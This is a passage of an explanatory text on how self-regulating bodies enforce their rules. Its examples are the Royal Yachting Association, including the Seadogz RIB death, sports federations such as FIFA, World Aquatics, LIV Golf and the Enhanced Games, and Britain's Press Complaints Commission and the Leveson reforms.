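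Competitors enforce most of the racing rules themselves. Suppose two boats are about to cross, and the one that should give way forces the other to swerve. The wronged crew shouts "Protest" and, unless the boat is small, flies a red flag. The offender can settle the matter immediately by taking a penalty, usually two full turns. If it doesn't, the other crew can submit a written protest after the race, and a protest committee hears both sides and their witnesses. If the committee finds a breach, it normally disqualifies the boat from that race. Its crew can appeal to the RYA against the committee's interpretation of the rules, but not against the facts it found.

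Like a New York broker owed a debt, the wronged crew sees the breach and has a reason to complain, since a successful protest may gain it a place. The usual penalty is also mild enough for committees to impose readily.

The committee can exclude a sailor from an event for misconduct, such as cheating or abusing an official, and report the case to the RYA, which can suspend the sailor's eligibility to compete in Britain. World Sailing can extend a suspension to other countries. A suspended sailor can still sail outside organised competition.

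The courts once gave the association's rules even more force. In July 1894 two large yachts, the *Satanita* and Lord Dunraven's *Valkyrie*, entered a Mudhook Yacht Club regatta on the Clyde. Both owners had promised the club in writing to obey the association's rules, one of which made an owner who broke them liable for "all damages". The *Satanita* broke a rule, ran into the *Valkyrie* and sank her. The *Satanita*'s owner, Clarke, relied on a shipping law that limited what an owner had to pay if he was not personally at fault. The limit was £8 per ton of his vessel, or £800 for a 100-ton yacht, far less than a large racing yacht cost.

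Each man had made his promise to the club, not directly to the other. In *Clarke v Dunraven* (1897), often called *The Satanita*, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still held that they had a contract with each other. Each had entered the race knowing that the other had accepted the same rules, and those rules made them liable to each other. The judges also held that "all damages" meant the whole loss, so Clarke could not rely on the limit.

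A club acting alone could only have threatened to exclude Clarke from future regattas, which would not have affected him if he gave up racing. The court made him pay whether or not he raced again. The New York Stock Exchange had needed less help from the judges because it already held the money from Des Marets's seat.

### Training

The RYA has run training schemes since 1970, and 2,300 independently owned centres in 58 countries now teach its courses, according to its letter to a coroner (RYA, 2025). It sets the standards for the courses and the conditions that recognised centres must meet, and it can withdraw recognition from a centre that breaks those conditions. The centre could still teach people to handle boats, but it could no longer award the RYA certificates that many of its customers want.

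Some of the value of those certificates comes from the state. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency, the UK's maritime regulator, accepts RYA qualifications for skippers of small commercial vessels, so a course can lead to paid work. The agency normally requires small boats in commercial use to have a safety certificate, but the RYA's *The Safety of Small Vessels in Commercial Use for Sport or Pleasure* lists an exemption for recognised centres that teach dinghy sailing, powerboating and similar activities in daylight, up to three miles out to sea. A school that lost recognition would lose both its courses and the exemption. Schools that teach the Yachtmaster scheme or advanced powerboating need certified boats anyway, so losing the exemption would matter less to them.

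### Leisure boating

Most people who go boating in Britain neither race nor run a school, and they need no licence to skipper a private leisure boat at sea. In *Skipper licensing*, the RYA opposes compulsory tests or licences for private recreational craft under 24 metres in load-line length or 80 gross tons. It argues that safety depends on knowledge, skill and experience, which it encourages people to gain through voluntary courses. It also lists its resistance to earlier licensing schemes among its successes.

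The RYA supports this position by claiming that leisure boating has long been safer in Britain than in many countries with compulsory licences, but it gives no figures and doesn't name the countries. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *Sport or Pleasure Code*, an assessment of new boating regulations, charts casualties to recreational vessels from 2018 to 2022 and finds no clear trend. The chart covers only accidents reported in Britain, so it cannot support a comparison with other countries.

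A fair comparison would need deaths per boat or, better, per hour spent afloat, counted in the same way in each country. Britain has no compulsory national register of leisure boats to supply the number of boats. Even a reliably lower British death rate would not show that licences are useless, because some countries may have introduced them in response to crowded waters or frequent accidents. The RYA's claim may be true, but the association has not published enough for anyone to check it.

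The association's interests are mixed. A compulsory test would probably bring its schools more pupils, so its opposition is not simply commercial. But many of its members own boats that a licence requirement would cover.

The RYA can teach people not to drink at the helm, but it has no power to ban it. Britain also has no licence for steering private boats that an authority could take away. In May 2022 a rigid inflatable boat left Poole Yacht Club after a regatta prize-giving and hit a buoy in the harbour. David Haw, a 24-year-old passenger, drowned. The helmsman had been drinking, and the inquest found that Haw had been unlawfully killed. According to Practical Boat Owner's *Coroner calls for boat law to deter drunk sailing*, the coroner was concerned that no legislation prohibited people from steering private boats under the influence of alcohol or drugs. She addressed her report, *David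 Haw* (Griffin, 2024), to the Transport Secretary and the RYA.

### The death of Emily Lewis

On 22 August 2020 a skipper took 11 paying passengers out on Southampton Water for an "experience ride" in the *Seadogz*, a rigid inflatable boat (RIB). The boat hit a navigation buoy at 38.4 knots (about 44 miles an hour). The impact threw Emily Lewis, aged 15, against the handhold in front of her seat, and she died in hospital that day.

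After the inquest, the assistant coroner sent a report, *Regulation 28* (Charles, 2024), to ten organisations, including the RYA, the regulator and the boat's manufacturer. Coroners use such reports to ask for action that could prevent future deaths, and the standard form includes a statement that the coroner believes the recipient has the power to act. The RYA replied on 9 January 2025 that it had little power in this case. It said it could set standards for its courses and recognised centres, but had no authority to "determine or enforce standards for operations within the small commercial vessel sector". It wrote that this was the job of the Maritime and Coastguard Agency or, in some circumstances, the local port or council.

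The RYA had written standards for this kind of trip. In 2008 a passenger on another RIB, the *Celtic Pioneer*, fractured her back, and the government's Marine Accident Investigation Branch found that safety standards varied considerably between operators. In March 2010 the RYA and the Passenger Boat Association, a trade body, each published guidance on fast passenger trips. In April 2019 they and British Marine, the leisure boating industry's trade association, combined the two documents into a voluntary code of practice.

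Sixteen months later the operator of the *Seadogz* was ignoring much of it, as the Marine Accident Investigation Branch's *Report on the investigation of the contact between the high-speed passenger craft* (2023) shows.

| What the voluntary code recommended | What happened on the *Seadogz* |
|---|---|
| Carry a second trained crew member | The skipper had no other crew, and neither did the skipper of the company's other boat that day |
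| Keep the boat in contact with the water and turn gently | The skipper made tight turns at speed and crossed a ferry's wake five times |
| Consider padding seat backs and handholds | Neither had padding |
| Adopt a safety management system and audit it | The company had no such system after ten years in business |

A safety management system is a set of written procedures for running trips, dealing with emergencies and learning from accidents. The company could have learned from accidents in 2012, 2013 and 2017 that seriously injured passengers on the same boat. In the 2017 accident, a man on the bench seat was thrown against the handhold in front of him. The company did not report the 2012 or 2017 accident to the investigators.

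The code sometimes used mandatory language. The RYA and its partners wrote that operators "must" run fast trips in port areas under a robust safety management system based on formal risk assessment, but operators faced no penalty for ignoring this.

The skipper was a qualified instructor and the principal of his own RYA-recognised training centre, so part of his living depended on the RYA. But the RYA's conditions covered how centres operated, and he was driving for a separate charter company. The RYA could have made the voluntary code a condition of recognition for any centre whose principal also ran passenger trips. That would have covered him, but not the many operators with no connection to a training centre.

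Another membership body, the Professional Charter Association, had a code that told members not to drive RIBs at speed through the wash of larger motor vessels, a rule that closely fitted this trip. The charter company had applied to join on 19 June 2020, and the association admitted it a week later without conditions. The skipper's training centre was also a member. The investigators could not establish why neither followed the code. Both could display their membership, though there was apparently almost no chance that anyone would check what happened on a trip.

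Following the voluntary code would probably have made the trip safer, especially with a second person keeping a lookout. But specialists commissioned by the investigators criticised the code for its pictures of passengers in poor sitting positions and for describing steering positions at the back of the boat as having good all-round visibility. The *Seadogz* skipper stood at the back, where his seated passengers and the raised bow blocked his view ahead.

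The law did no better, and on crewing and seating it was less strict than the industry's own advice. The statutory code of the time did not require a safety management system or seats that gave any particular protection in a crash. It advised against running a boat single-handed but allowed it under certain conditions. The local council licensed pleasure boats, but a 1907 Act prevented it from licensing the *Seadogz* because the boat already held a certificate under the national code.

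### Giving the voluntary code some force

Two other bodies added a penalty for ignoring the industry's advice. After the accident, British Marine told its members that they had to follow the voluntary code to belong. An operator that ignores the code now risks losing its membership, but it can resign and keep selling rides.

Marine Industry News' *New HSPV Voluntary Code ensures balance between passenger safety and fun* reports that the Port of London Authority had used an earlier version of the code, the passenger boat industry's own guidance, as a licensing requirement for operators on the tidal Thames. An operator there who refused to follow it could not lawfully run trips. The RYA urged operators to follow much the same advice, and British Marine required its members to, but neither could stop an operator from trading.

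The rule took much longer to become compulsory nationwide. After the *Celtic Pioneer* accident, the investigators asked the regulator and the RYA to revise the statutory code so that its crewing requirements took account of a boat's speed and the type of trip. While the investigators were reporting on another RIB injury from 2010, the regulator told them it aimed to publish a new code in late 2011, but it published the code 14 years later than that. Further recommendations followed in 2015 and 2017, and after the *Seadogz* accident the investigators called the new code "long overdue".

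The Sport or Pleasure Vessel Code came into force on 12 December 2025. It applied to new vessels from that day, according to the government's guidance page, *The sport or pleasure vessel code* (2025). Existing vessels must comply by their next renewal examination or within three years of the code coming into force, whichever is later.

### Did the death influence the statutory code?

The regulator had promised a new code nine years before the death, so the death did not start the process. It is harder to say whether it changed what the code requires. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency (2025) told the coroner that when it received the investigators' recommendations on 17 November 2023, the draft already contained better seating requirements, wider use of automatic identification systems, which broadcast a vessel's position, and a compulsory safety management system. It added that the investigation's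 findings and recommendations had "informed" the draft. The Department for Transport (2025) gave the coroner a similar account.

The *Seadogz* accident may still have prompted some of the changes that were already in the draft, since November 2023 was more than three years after the death and the investigators had published an interim report in 2021. The agency also had good reason to show that it had been acting before anyone told it to. But its 2018 code for workboats had already recommended safety management systems, so that idea predates the accident.

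The one measure that clearly resulted from the accident, a study of how seats, handholds and restraints protect people of different sizes in a sudden stop, was not ready for the 2025 code. The investigators recommended the study, and the agency agreed to commission it, expected the results by the summer of 2026 and planned to use them in the next version. Emily Lewis could not reach her handhold while sitting back in her seat, so the study addresses the cause of her injuries more directly than anything the agency described in the 2025 code. The evidence suggests only that her death added pressure and informed parts of a code that the government already intended to write.

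### Why the government chose compulsion

In its *Consultation Document* on the new rules, the regulator considered updating the code and keeping it voluntary, but rejected this because it expected too few operators to comply. It also warned of poor uptake in its impact assessment, where it assumed that many of the affected boats already met most or all of the new requirements. The two positions are compatible because those boats already had to meet the older statutory codes. But neither document measured how many operators followed the existing voluntary code, so the regulator's case against a voluntary code rested more on judgment than data.

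Defenders of the RYA's approach can point to the government's delays. The RYA and its partners published guidance within two years of the *Celtic Pioneer* accident, while the government took 17 years to replace its code. On 4 December 2025, eight days before the new rules took effect, the House of Lords Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee's *44th Report* (2025) drew them to the special attention of the House. The International Institute of Marine Surveying summarised the criticism in *UK Lords Committee criticises delay in implementing recommendations from marine accident reports*. A 2015 recommendation on inspecting boats before offshore races had taken ten years to implement, and a similar incident had happened in the meantime. The regulator had no timetable for two other recommendations that concerned vessels under the new regulations, and the committee called the delays unacceptable.

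The RYA's reply to the coroner shows a drawback of voluntary action. It supported better seats and handrails on new boats but argued that altering existing ones would be unworkable, and it preferred to educate their operators. It also opposed temporary measures while the new code was pending, because they might confuse operators. It had paused its own revision of the voluntary code for a similar reason, and the investigators agreed with that pause. But passengers on existing boats still had to rely on operators' willingness to learn, which had not protected anyone on the *Seadogz*.

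The RYA also told the coroner that it would be wrong to apply the new code to every small commercial boat used only in sheltered waters such as estuaries, and that the rules there should be proportionate to the risk. But the *Seadogz* was in such waters when it hit the buoy, and the investigators noted that the boat needed to meet only a more limited code for inland boats. The draft regulations covered seagoing vessels, so an operator who never leaves Southampton Water could still fall outside them.

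An owner and a skipper who put to sea in breach of the regulations' requirements each commit an offence, with a maximum penalty of two years in prison and an unlimited fine. Private boats remain exempt. The RYA's *Pleasure Vessels and the UK Merchant Shipping Regulations* quotes the definition, which includes a boat that an individual owns and uses only for pleasure with immediate family or friends. The law now protects paying strangers but leaves the safety of family and friends to the skipper's judgment, as the RYA had wanted.

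The RYA helps enforce the new code. It is one of several bodies that issue safety certificates on the regulator's behalf, so it can refuse one to an operator whose boat does not comply. The operator can apply to another certifying body, but the same code applies there.

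## What keeps clubs and athletes inside a sports federation?

The Royal Yachting Association (RYA) can bar a sailor from racing in Britain, and World Sailing can extend the ban to other countries. Most Olympic sports, and football (soccer), work in much the same way but with far more money involved. People in sport call this arrangement the pyramid.

An American swimmer joins a club that belongs to USA Swimming, the national body, which runs the national championships. USA Swimming belongs to World Aquatics, the international federation, which writes the rules and runs the world championships. The International Olympic Committee (IOC) recognizes one federation for each sport and relies on it to organize that sport at the Games. In football, clubs belong to national associations, which belong to FIFA, the world federation that runs the World Cup, and to a continental body such as UEFA in Europe.

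Each level of a sports federation promises to obey the one above and enforce its decisions, so a ban imposed at the top applies at every level below. After the Uruguayan striker Luis Suárez bit an opponent at the 2014 World Cup, FIFA banned him from all football for four months. He was playing for his country at the time, but the ban also kept him from playing for his club because every national association has agreed to enforce FIFA's penalties.

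Anyone can hire a pool and hold a race, so a federation's power comes mainly from access to the top event. The Olympic 100 meters is held once every four years, and winning it matters because nearly all the best sprinters want to compete in it. A rival organizer that holds a race over the same distance can't award the Olympic title. For an elite athlete, the value of membership, V, is therefore most of the value of a career.

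### One court for sport

A ban is of little use to a federation if a judge in the athlete's home country can lift it, so federations try to keep disputes out of ordinary courts. They send disputes to the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), a private tribunal in Lausanne, Switzerland, that the IOC set up in 1984. Athletes accept its authority when they sign an entry form or join a body whose statutes name it. If a federation punishes an athlete, they can appeal to CAS, where a panel, normally of three arbitrators, reconsiders both the facts and the law. The panel's decision binds both sides. The loser can appeal only to the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which overturns decisions on a few narrow grounds, such as an unfair hearing.

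Federations can enforce most awards themselves by refusing the athlete's entry. If a club won't pay what it owes, FIFA can stop it from registering new players until it does. If that fails, national courts can enforce the award, since the New York Convention of 1958 commits more than 170 countries to enforcing foreign arbitration awards. The House of Lords made the *Satanita*'s owner keep a promise under British law, and CAS can get a similar result almost anywhere.

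Critics object that athletes don't freely agree to arbitration at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS). The German speed skater Claudia Pechstein, for example, had to accept it or give up her profession. Her federation banned her in 2009 over abnormal blood values. In 2018 the European Court of Human Rights agreed that arbitration had been compulsory for her and ruled that she should have had a public hearing, but it accepted that CAS was independent enough.

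The EU's highest court went further in August 2025. Royal Football Club Seraing, a Belgian club, had raised money by transferring part of some players' economic rights, which normally means a share of their future transfer fees, to Doyen Sports, a Maltese company. FIFA, which forbids such deals, fined the club and barred it from registering new players for several periods. CAS and then the Swiss court upheld the penalties. Seraing argued in Belgium that FIFA's rule broke EU law, but two Belgian courts held that the CAS award had settled the matter.

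*Football* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, explains why review by the Swiss court was not enough. FIFA had imposed arbitration on the club, and the Swiss court, being outside the EU, cannot refer questions of EU law to the Court of Justice. National courts in the EU must now be able to examine in depth whether a CAS award is consistent with EU public policy, meaning the Union's fundamental legal rules. They must also be able to grant interim relief, such as suspending a penalty while they decide, and, where a federation has broken competition or free-movement law, to award damages and order it to stop.

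Interim relief may matter most to athletes, whose careers can end before their cases do. But much of the old system survives. White & Case's *Court of Justice of the European Union delivers ruling in Royal Football*, a law firm's summary, notes that the judges accepted compulsory arbitration as potentially legitimate because it helps sports bodies settle disputes uniformly. The ruling also doesn't give national courts a general power to retry factual questions, such as whether a swimmer took a drug. Wolters Kluwer's *The CJEU's Judgment in RFC Seraing v. FIFA* argues that arbitration awards are now less final, which is probably right for rules that restrict business. For a club with a good competition-law argument, p, the chance of punishment under such rules, is therefore lower than before.

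### The European Super League

On April 18, 2021, twelve of Europe's richest football clubs (six English, three Spanish and three Italian) announced a Super League. They planned to stay in their national leagues but replace UEFA's Champions League with a midweek competition in which the founders had permanent places. JPMorgan Chase agreed to finance it, and the founders expected to share €3.5 billion at the start.

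UEFA and the football authorities of the three countries replied that they would bar the clubs from every other competition, and that the players might lose the right to play for their national teams. By the night of April 20 all six English clubs had said they were pulling out. Atlético Madrid, Inter and Milan followed the next day, but Real Madrid, Barcelona and Juventus did not withdraw.

The federations' threat does not explain this pattern very well, because all twelve clubs faced it. The clubs had also expected it, and on April 20 a Madrid court, at the Super League company's request, ordered UEFA and FIFA not to punish them while the case continued. Carrying out the threat would also have badly hurt UEFA's finances, since it would have had to sell a Champions League without many of its most popular teams.

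The English clubs also faced pressure from supporters, players and the government. Supporters were furious, and on April 20 about a thousand people blocked the road outside Chelsea's stadium before a match. Liverpool's players publicly opposed the plan. The government told Parliament that it would do whatever was needed to stop the league, including passing a law, and Boris Johnson, the prime minister, reportedly talked of dropping a "legislative bomb". Clubs can sometimes defeat a federation's ban in court, but they had no comparable way to stop an act of Parliament.

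Pressure from fans and government therefore looks like the main reason the English clubs left, and the league was hardly worth having without those clubs. It is much harder to separate the effect of fans from that of government, because ministers were responding to the fans. Fans didn't have the same effect everywhere. Bayern Munich and Borussia Dortmund, whose members hold most of the votes under German rules, refused to join. Real Madrid and Barcelona also belong to their members, but they badly needed the money and were among the last to give up on the league.

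UEFA then used the failure to write a stronger contract. In May 2021 nine of the clubs agreed to give up 5 percent of one season's revenue from European competitions and to donate a combined €15 million to children's and community football. Each also agreed to pay a €100 million fine, F in the compliance condition, if it ever joined an unauthorized competition again. In December 2023 the EU court held that the approval rules behind UEFA's original threat, as they then stood, broke competition law.

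### LIV Golf

The Super League's members could not meet the conditions attached to its money, but in golf, a new league did receive its funding. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund financed LIV Golf, which held its first event near London in June 2022. The PGA Tour, the main American circuit, declared 17 players who took part ineligible for its own tournaments.

The threat had failed to keep them because LIV more than replaced what they lost. In *LIV Golf Joins a Long List of Leagues* (2026), the economist Wooten mentions nine-figure contracts and tournaments with $30 million in prize money. The Tour also had no pyramid above it. Separate bodies run golf's four major championships, and they let LIV players who qualified compete. Brooks Koepka won the PGA Championship in 2023 and Bryson DeChambeau won the US Open in 2024, both as LIV players. Qualifying became harder, though, because the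 organization that runs the official world ranking refused in 2023 to award points for LIV events. Greg Norman, then LIV's chief executive, tried to earn points through the MENA Tour, a small circuit in the Middle East and North Africa.

The PGA Tour and the Saudi fund announced a framework for a merger in 2023 but never completed it. In 2026 the fund, which had put more than $5 billion into LIV Golf, said it would stop funding the league after that season. CBS News' *LIV Golf shutting down after debtors bail and players head for exits* covers the collapse. LIV filed for bankruptcy on September 8. An investor, BC Partners Credit, pledged $300 million for a cheaper version of the league, but leading players such as Jon Rahm and Tyrrell Hatton weren't interested. On November 5 LIV said it would close, though it was still inviting offers for its assets, according to The National's *LIV Golf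 to wind down after Saudi funding withdrawal* (2026).

The PGA Tour treated the players differently. Koepka had already returned early in 2026 under a special program for recent major winners, which required him to give $5 million to charity and forgo five years of the equity grants that the Tour gives its players. Patrick Reed and others who left LIV received one-year suspensions. Rahm was ready to accept Koepka's terms, according to Field Level Media's *Jon Rahm willing to accept penalties for possible PGA return* (2026), but the Tour had closed the program. The Tour's chief executive, Brian Rolapp, said on November 16 that it had no plans to reopen the program and that "rules matter and they will be enforced", according to Reuters' *PGA Tour not planning return program for ex-LIV players, CEO says* (2026).

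The European tour was more welcoming. ABC News' *LIV players offered a European tour lifeline* (2026) reports that the tour signed agreements with nine LIV players, including the major champions Dustin Johnson and Cameron Smith, for a set number of invitations. Others, including DeChambeau and Hatton, already had a right to play there. The tour left out about two dozen more, ten of whom had won on the PGA Tour. Although the two tours are allies, the European agreements weaken the American ban because a suspended star can now spend the year on another respected tour.

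Stars and lesser players might see the episode differently, as a simplified example with invented figures shows. Suppose each has ten years left to play. The star earns $8 million a year on the established tour, or $25 million with the rival, and can return after a one-year ban if the rival closes. The lesser player earns $2 million on the tour, or $4 million with the rival, and cannot return.

| Total over ten years | Stays on the tour | Leaves, and the rival lasts | Leaves, and the rival closes after four years |
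|---|---|---|---|
| Star | $80 million | $250 million | $140 million |
| Lesser player | $20 million | $40 million | $16 million |

While a federation controls the only event worth entering, the net loss to a player from being banned (V) is large. A rival event that pays players to enter reduces V by the amount it pays. For a star, V falls below zero, so he gains by leaving even if the rival fails. A lesser player gains only if the rival survives, so the ban deters him if he doubts that it will. The federation may still detect and punish every breach, as the PGA Tour did, but punishment no longer deters the star.

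Wooten places LIV in a long line of leagues that challenged an established one and lost, and attributes most of the pattern to who gets to hire the players. The PGA Tour outlasted LIV, as its defenders can point out, but because the Saudi fund stopped paying. For four years, Tour members had held out the prospect of leaving, and the Tour had raised its prize money to keep them. The extra money benefited golfers, but the Tour was now paying for loyalty that its rules alone had once secured.

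### Boxing loses its federation

The IOC can exclude an international federation, as it did in boxing. It suspended the International Boxing Association (IBA) in 2019 over its finances, governance and judging, and organized the boxing at the next two summer Games without it. In June 2023 the IOC withdrew its recognition of the IBA, and CAS upheld the decision in April 2024.

The International Boxing Association (IBA) had money but no longer had a route to the Olympics. Gazprom, the Russian state gas company, had sponsored the IBA, and the IBA promised prizes to medalists at the 2024 Paris Games. The IOC left boxing off the initial program for Los Angeles in 2028 and told national bodies that the sport needed a new federation. Several of them had founded one, World Boxing, in April 2023, and it had more than 100 members by late 2025. The IOC provisionally recognized World Boxing in February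 2025 and restored boxing to the program a month later.

LIV could hire golfers one at a time, but the IBA had to keep entire national federations, and in many countries those federations depend on public money that governments reserve for Olympic sports. Prize money for a few champions could not replace that funding. Expulsion was also unusually easy for the IOC because it could run an Olympic boxing tournament itself, whereas UEFA would have had more difficulty replacing Real Madrid.

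Still, the IOC took seven years to expel the IBA after loud complaints about judging at the 2016 Games. In the meantime, boxers had to belong to national bodies that answered to a federation the IOC no longer trusted.

### The Enhanced Games

LIV players broke a rule about where members could play, whereas the Enhanced Games rejected a rule about how athletes prepare by allowing drugs banned in Olympic sport. Swimmers, sprinters and weightlifters competed at the event in Las Vegas on May 24, 2026. A win paid $250,000 and a world record $1 million, according to Farrant (2026) in *Inside the Enhanced Games*, while the IOC pays no prize money.

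World Aquatics had responded in June 2025 with a bylaw that bars anyone who supports, endorses or takes part in such an event from its competitions and from any post with the federation (World Aquatics, 2025). The ban covers coaches, officials and doctors as well as swimmers, and the federation's bureau decides each case separately. It applies even to swimmers who enter without taking drugs, so it punishes competing for a rival as well as doping. Enhanced Games founder Aron D'Souza called the ban a way of "protecting a monopoly" (BBC, *World Aquatics to ban anyone from Enhanced Games*). The organizers sued for $800 million, but a federal judge dismissed the case in November 2025 and they did not refile it, the Associated Press reported.

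The results did little to embarrass the federations. Bangor University (2026) counted one world record in 22 events. The Greek swimmer Kristian Gkolomeev won the 50-meter freestyle in 20.81 seconds, 0.07 seconds faster than the world record, but he used banned substances and wore a banned suit, so the time will not count officially. Three of the winners said they were drug-free, including Fred Kerley, who won the men's 100 meters in 9.97 seconds, a time that would have put him last in the 2024 Olympic final. His race had four interruptions, including false starts, and results from a single evening are weak evidence of how much the drugs help.

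Kerley may have had little left to lose from a ban for entering the Enhanced Games, because athletics officials had already provisionally suspended him in August 2025 for missing drug tests. Hunter Armstrong, an Olympic gold medalist in swimming, had much more to lose because he hoped to compete at the 2028 Los Angeles Olympics. He entered the Enhanced Games without taking drugs and won $375,000. According to SwimSwam's *Hunter Armstrong On Toyota U.S. Nationals Psych Sheet* (2026), he then entered the US national championships, because USA Swimming has no bylaw banning Enhanced Games competitors. World Aquatics had only encouraged its national members to adopt its ban. It was still unclear whether he could compete at international meets.

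If World Aquatics excludes Armstrong, he may have grounds to appeal. Its bylaw allows appeals only to the Court of Arbitration for Sport, which SwimSwam notes has struck down earlier penalties that went beyond the World Anti-Doping Code, the common rulebook on doping. Armstrong says eight members of the US national team, including Olympic gold medalists, have asked how to enter the next Enhanced Games (Stewart, 2026, *Hunter Armstrong On Racing Clean At Enhanced Games, Getting Paid*). He has an interest in making the event sound popular, but even two or three such recruits would test the ban more than Kerley did.

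The Enhanced Games will need money to hold many more events. Front Office Sports' *Enhanced Games Parent Company Posts $62M Loss After Debut Event* (2026) reports that the organizers' parent company lost $61.9 million in the second quarter on revenue of $17.7 million, and that its shares had fallen almost 84 percent since the start of the year. The company planned another Games and some smaller, cheaper events. It also sells supplements and medical services, which the Games advertise. A rival that exists partly to sell something else can survive losses that would close an ordinary sports league.

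### Police, public money and a football regulator

Federations need the state most on doping, because their own tests catch so few people. *Doping in Two Elite Athletics Competitions Assessed by Randomized-Response Surveys* (Ulrich et al., 2018) estimated that about 44 percent of athletes surveyed at the 2011 world championships had doped in the previous year, using a method that hides any one person's answer. Tests at the championships caught about 0.5 percent. If the estimate is right, those tests caught roughly one doper in ninety. Athletes also face tests throughout the year, so their overall chance of being caught is higher, and some may have misunderstood the survey. But if that chance were 1 percent, an athlete who expected to gain $50,000 by doping would need a career worth more than $5 million for the risk to outweigh the gain.

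Police can search a car or seize a phone, which no federation can do. Cycling's drug tests had missed the Festina team's doping program until French customs officers stopped one of its cars in 1998 and found hundreds of doses. Governments also pay half the core budget of the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees the World Anti-Doping Code, and the Olympic movement pays the rest. This gives governments some leverage, and the United States withheld its 2024 contribution in a dispute over how WADA had handled positive tests by 23 Chinese swimmers. WADA could not ban people who had already left their federations to join the Enhanced Games. Before the event, it asked governments and police to consider whether athletes who doped there, or the doctors who supplied them, might be breaking criminal laws, according to Swimming World's *WADA Hails Final Dismissal of Enhanced Games Lawsuit*.

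Federations are much less accepting of government interference. FIFA suspended India's football association in August 2022 because a committee appointed by the country's Supreme Court was running it. The suspension put at risk the under-17 women's World Cup, which India was due to host. The tournament was valuable enough to India that the court dissolved the committee, and FIFA lifted the suspension within two weeks.

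England has nevertheless put a public authority over its clubs. The government promised a review of football during the Super League crisis, and the Football Governance Act 2025 created the Independent Football Regulator, which licenses clubs in the top five divisions of the men's game, checks their finances and vets their owners. Supporters of the law pointed to clubs such as Bury. The English Football League expelled the 134-year-old club under its rules in 2019, after the owner failed to show that the club could pay its debts, and its fans were left without a team to watch.

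The Premier League argued that a regulator could deter investment, and UEFA warned the government in 2024 that political interference might cost England its place at the 2028 European Championship, which it is co-hosting. Ministers dropped a clause that would have made the regulator consider the government's foreign and trade policy when judging new owners, but they kept the power to prohibit clubs from joining breakaway competitions. An English club that signed up for a second Super League would now be breaking the law, regardless of how UEFA responded.

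## What happens to an industry's rules when leaving costs little?

In January 2011, a British newspaper group left the body that enforced its industry's code of conduct and lost almost nothing, whereas a swimmer who defies World Aquatics risks a great deal.

### The Press Complaints Commission

British publishers set up the Press Complaints Commission (PCC) in 1991 to apply a code of practice written by a committee of editors. Seven of its 17 members were editors and the other ten, including the chair, were members of the public. Anyone could complain for free that a newspaper had been inaccurate or intrusive. The PCC's staff usually negotiated a correction or an apology. If that failed, the PCC could rule against the paper and require it to print the ruling, but it could not fine the paper or award compensation.

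Publishers were free to leave, and they funded the Press Complaints Commission through a voluntary levy, based mainly on circulation, which the Press Standards Board of Finance (PressBoF) collected. *The Press Complaints Commission and Its Effectiveness*, part of the 2012 report of the judge-led Leveson Inquiry, describes the system as a network of implied contracts that publishers honored for as long as it suited them.

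Northern & Shell, Richard Desmond's company, owned the *Daily Express*, the *Daily Star*, their Sunday editions and *OK!* magazine. According to a statement by PressBoF (2011), it paid no levy from January 2008 to mid-February 2009, after a quarrel with a separate trade association over fees. The unpaid levy came to nearly £200,000, or about £175,000 a year. The PCC kept ruling on complaints about the company's papers, so it received the service for free.

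In November 2010 the company gave notice that it would leave the system at the end of the year. PressBoF tried to change Desmond's mind, failed, and then announced that it had moved to "exclude" the company's titles. Exclusion was the heaviest penalty in the system, but the company had already decided to leave.

Readers bore most of the immediate harm, because the PCC stopped handling complaints about the excluded papers. PressBoF wrote to the Central Office of Information, which had leverage over publishers because it bought advertising for the government. In its reply, filed with PressBoF's *Minutes of meeting of Directors* (2011), the Office called the move inconsistent with good practice and promised to monitor the issue closely, but did not mention any loss of advertising.

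Later in the month the papers left, the *Express* still corrected a false claim about disability benefits after the fact-checking charity Full Fact complained. Full Fact reported the correction in *Express corrects claim on Incapacity Benefit* (2011). However, one correction in the first month is little evidence of how the papers behaved in the following years.

Northern & Shell told the PCC that it was leaving to save money (Slattery, 2011, *PCC budget not hit by Northern & Shell*). Desmond and his editorial director later told the Leveson Inquiry that a key factor was their loss of confidence in the PCC's independence. The inquiry thought this might be partly self-serving, but found it easy to understand. On either account, membership was worth less to the company than the levy.

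The remaining members had more to lose. In a letter to PressBoF, the PCC's chair, Baroness Buscombe, warned that a long absence would affect how the public and legislators saw the system. The culture secretary had just announced a new communications law, and Buscombe feared that an apparent weakness in press regulation would come up for debate.

### What Leveson found

The greater damage came from a newspaper that had stayed in the Press Complaints Commission (PCC). In July 2011 the public learned that the *News of the World* had hacked the voicemail of Milly Dowler, a murdered schoolgirl. The PCC had looked into phone hacking at the paper in 2007 and 2009, and its reports appeared to clear the paper of serious misconduct. According to Ed Miliband, then leader of the opposition, the PCC's chair admitted that she had been lied to but could do nothing about it.

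Lord Justice Leveson concluded that those reports gave "false comfort to policy-makers and the public". Membership had given the *News of the World* cover it would not have had outside the system.

Leveson blamed the system's design more than its staff, whom he praised for settling complaints and stopping photographers from pursuing the young twin siblings of Madeleine McCann, who had disappeared. Everyone on PressBoF and on the committee that wrote the code was a serving industry figure. The PCC's 16 employees barely had the money to handle complaints, let alone investigate a newspaper that was hiding something. PressBoF replied that it had never refused a request for extra funds. Leveson thought this missed the point, because the PCC knew who paid for it and would have found it hard to ask.

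Leveson wanted the press to set up a new regulator, which an independent body would check. Publishers that joined a recognized regulator would gain certain legal protections, according to the media law blog Inforrm (2012). Leveson called legislation to support this "essential", according to *Leveson recommends legislation to underpin independent self-regulatory system*.

The industry had reason to doubt that ministers would carry this through. The Leveson report was the seventh government-commissioned report on concerns about the press in less than 70 years, according to its summary, reproduced in Scoop's *Leveson Inquiry report into UK press*.

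### Making membership valuable by law

Parliament tried to supply the missing incentive in section 40 of the Crime and Courts Act 2013. The loser of an English civil case normally pays most of the winner's legal costs. Under section 40, a publisher outside a recognized regulator would normally have paid both sides' costs in a libel or privacy case, even if it won. A publisher inside one would normally not have had to pay the other side's costs, even if it lost. A recognized regulator had to offer cheap arbitration, and the idea was that a publisher that denied people this option should pay for the court case instead. Judges could depart from these rules where applying them would be unjust.

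Suppose a publisher defends five such cases a year, wins three, and each side spends £200,000 on each case. If the loser pays both sides' costs, the publisher pays £800,000 for the two cases it loses. Under section 40 it would pay both sides' costs in all five, or £2 million. Joining a recognized regulator would save it at least £1.2 million a year, about seven times what Northern & Shell saved by withholding the levy.

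The levy rose with circulation, but the penalty did not depend on a publisher's size, so a small local paper that fought and won one case would still have owed £400,000.

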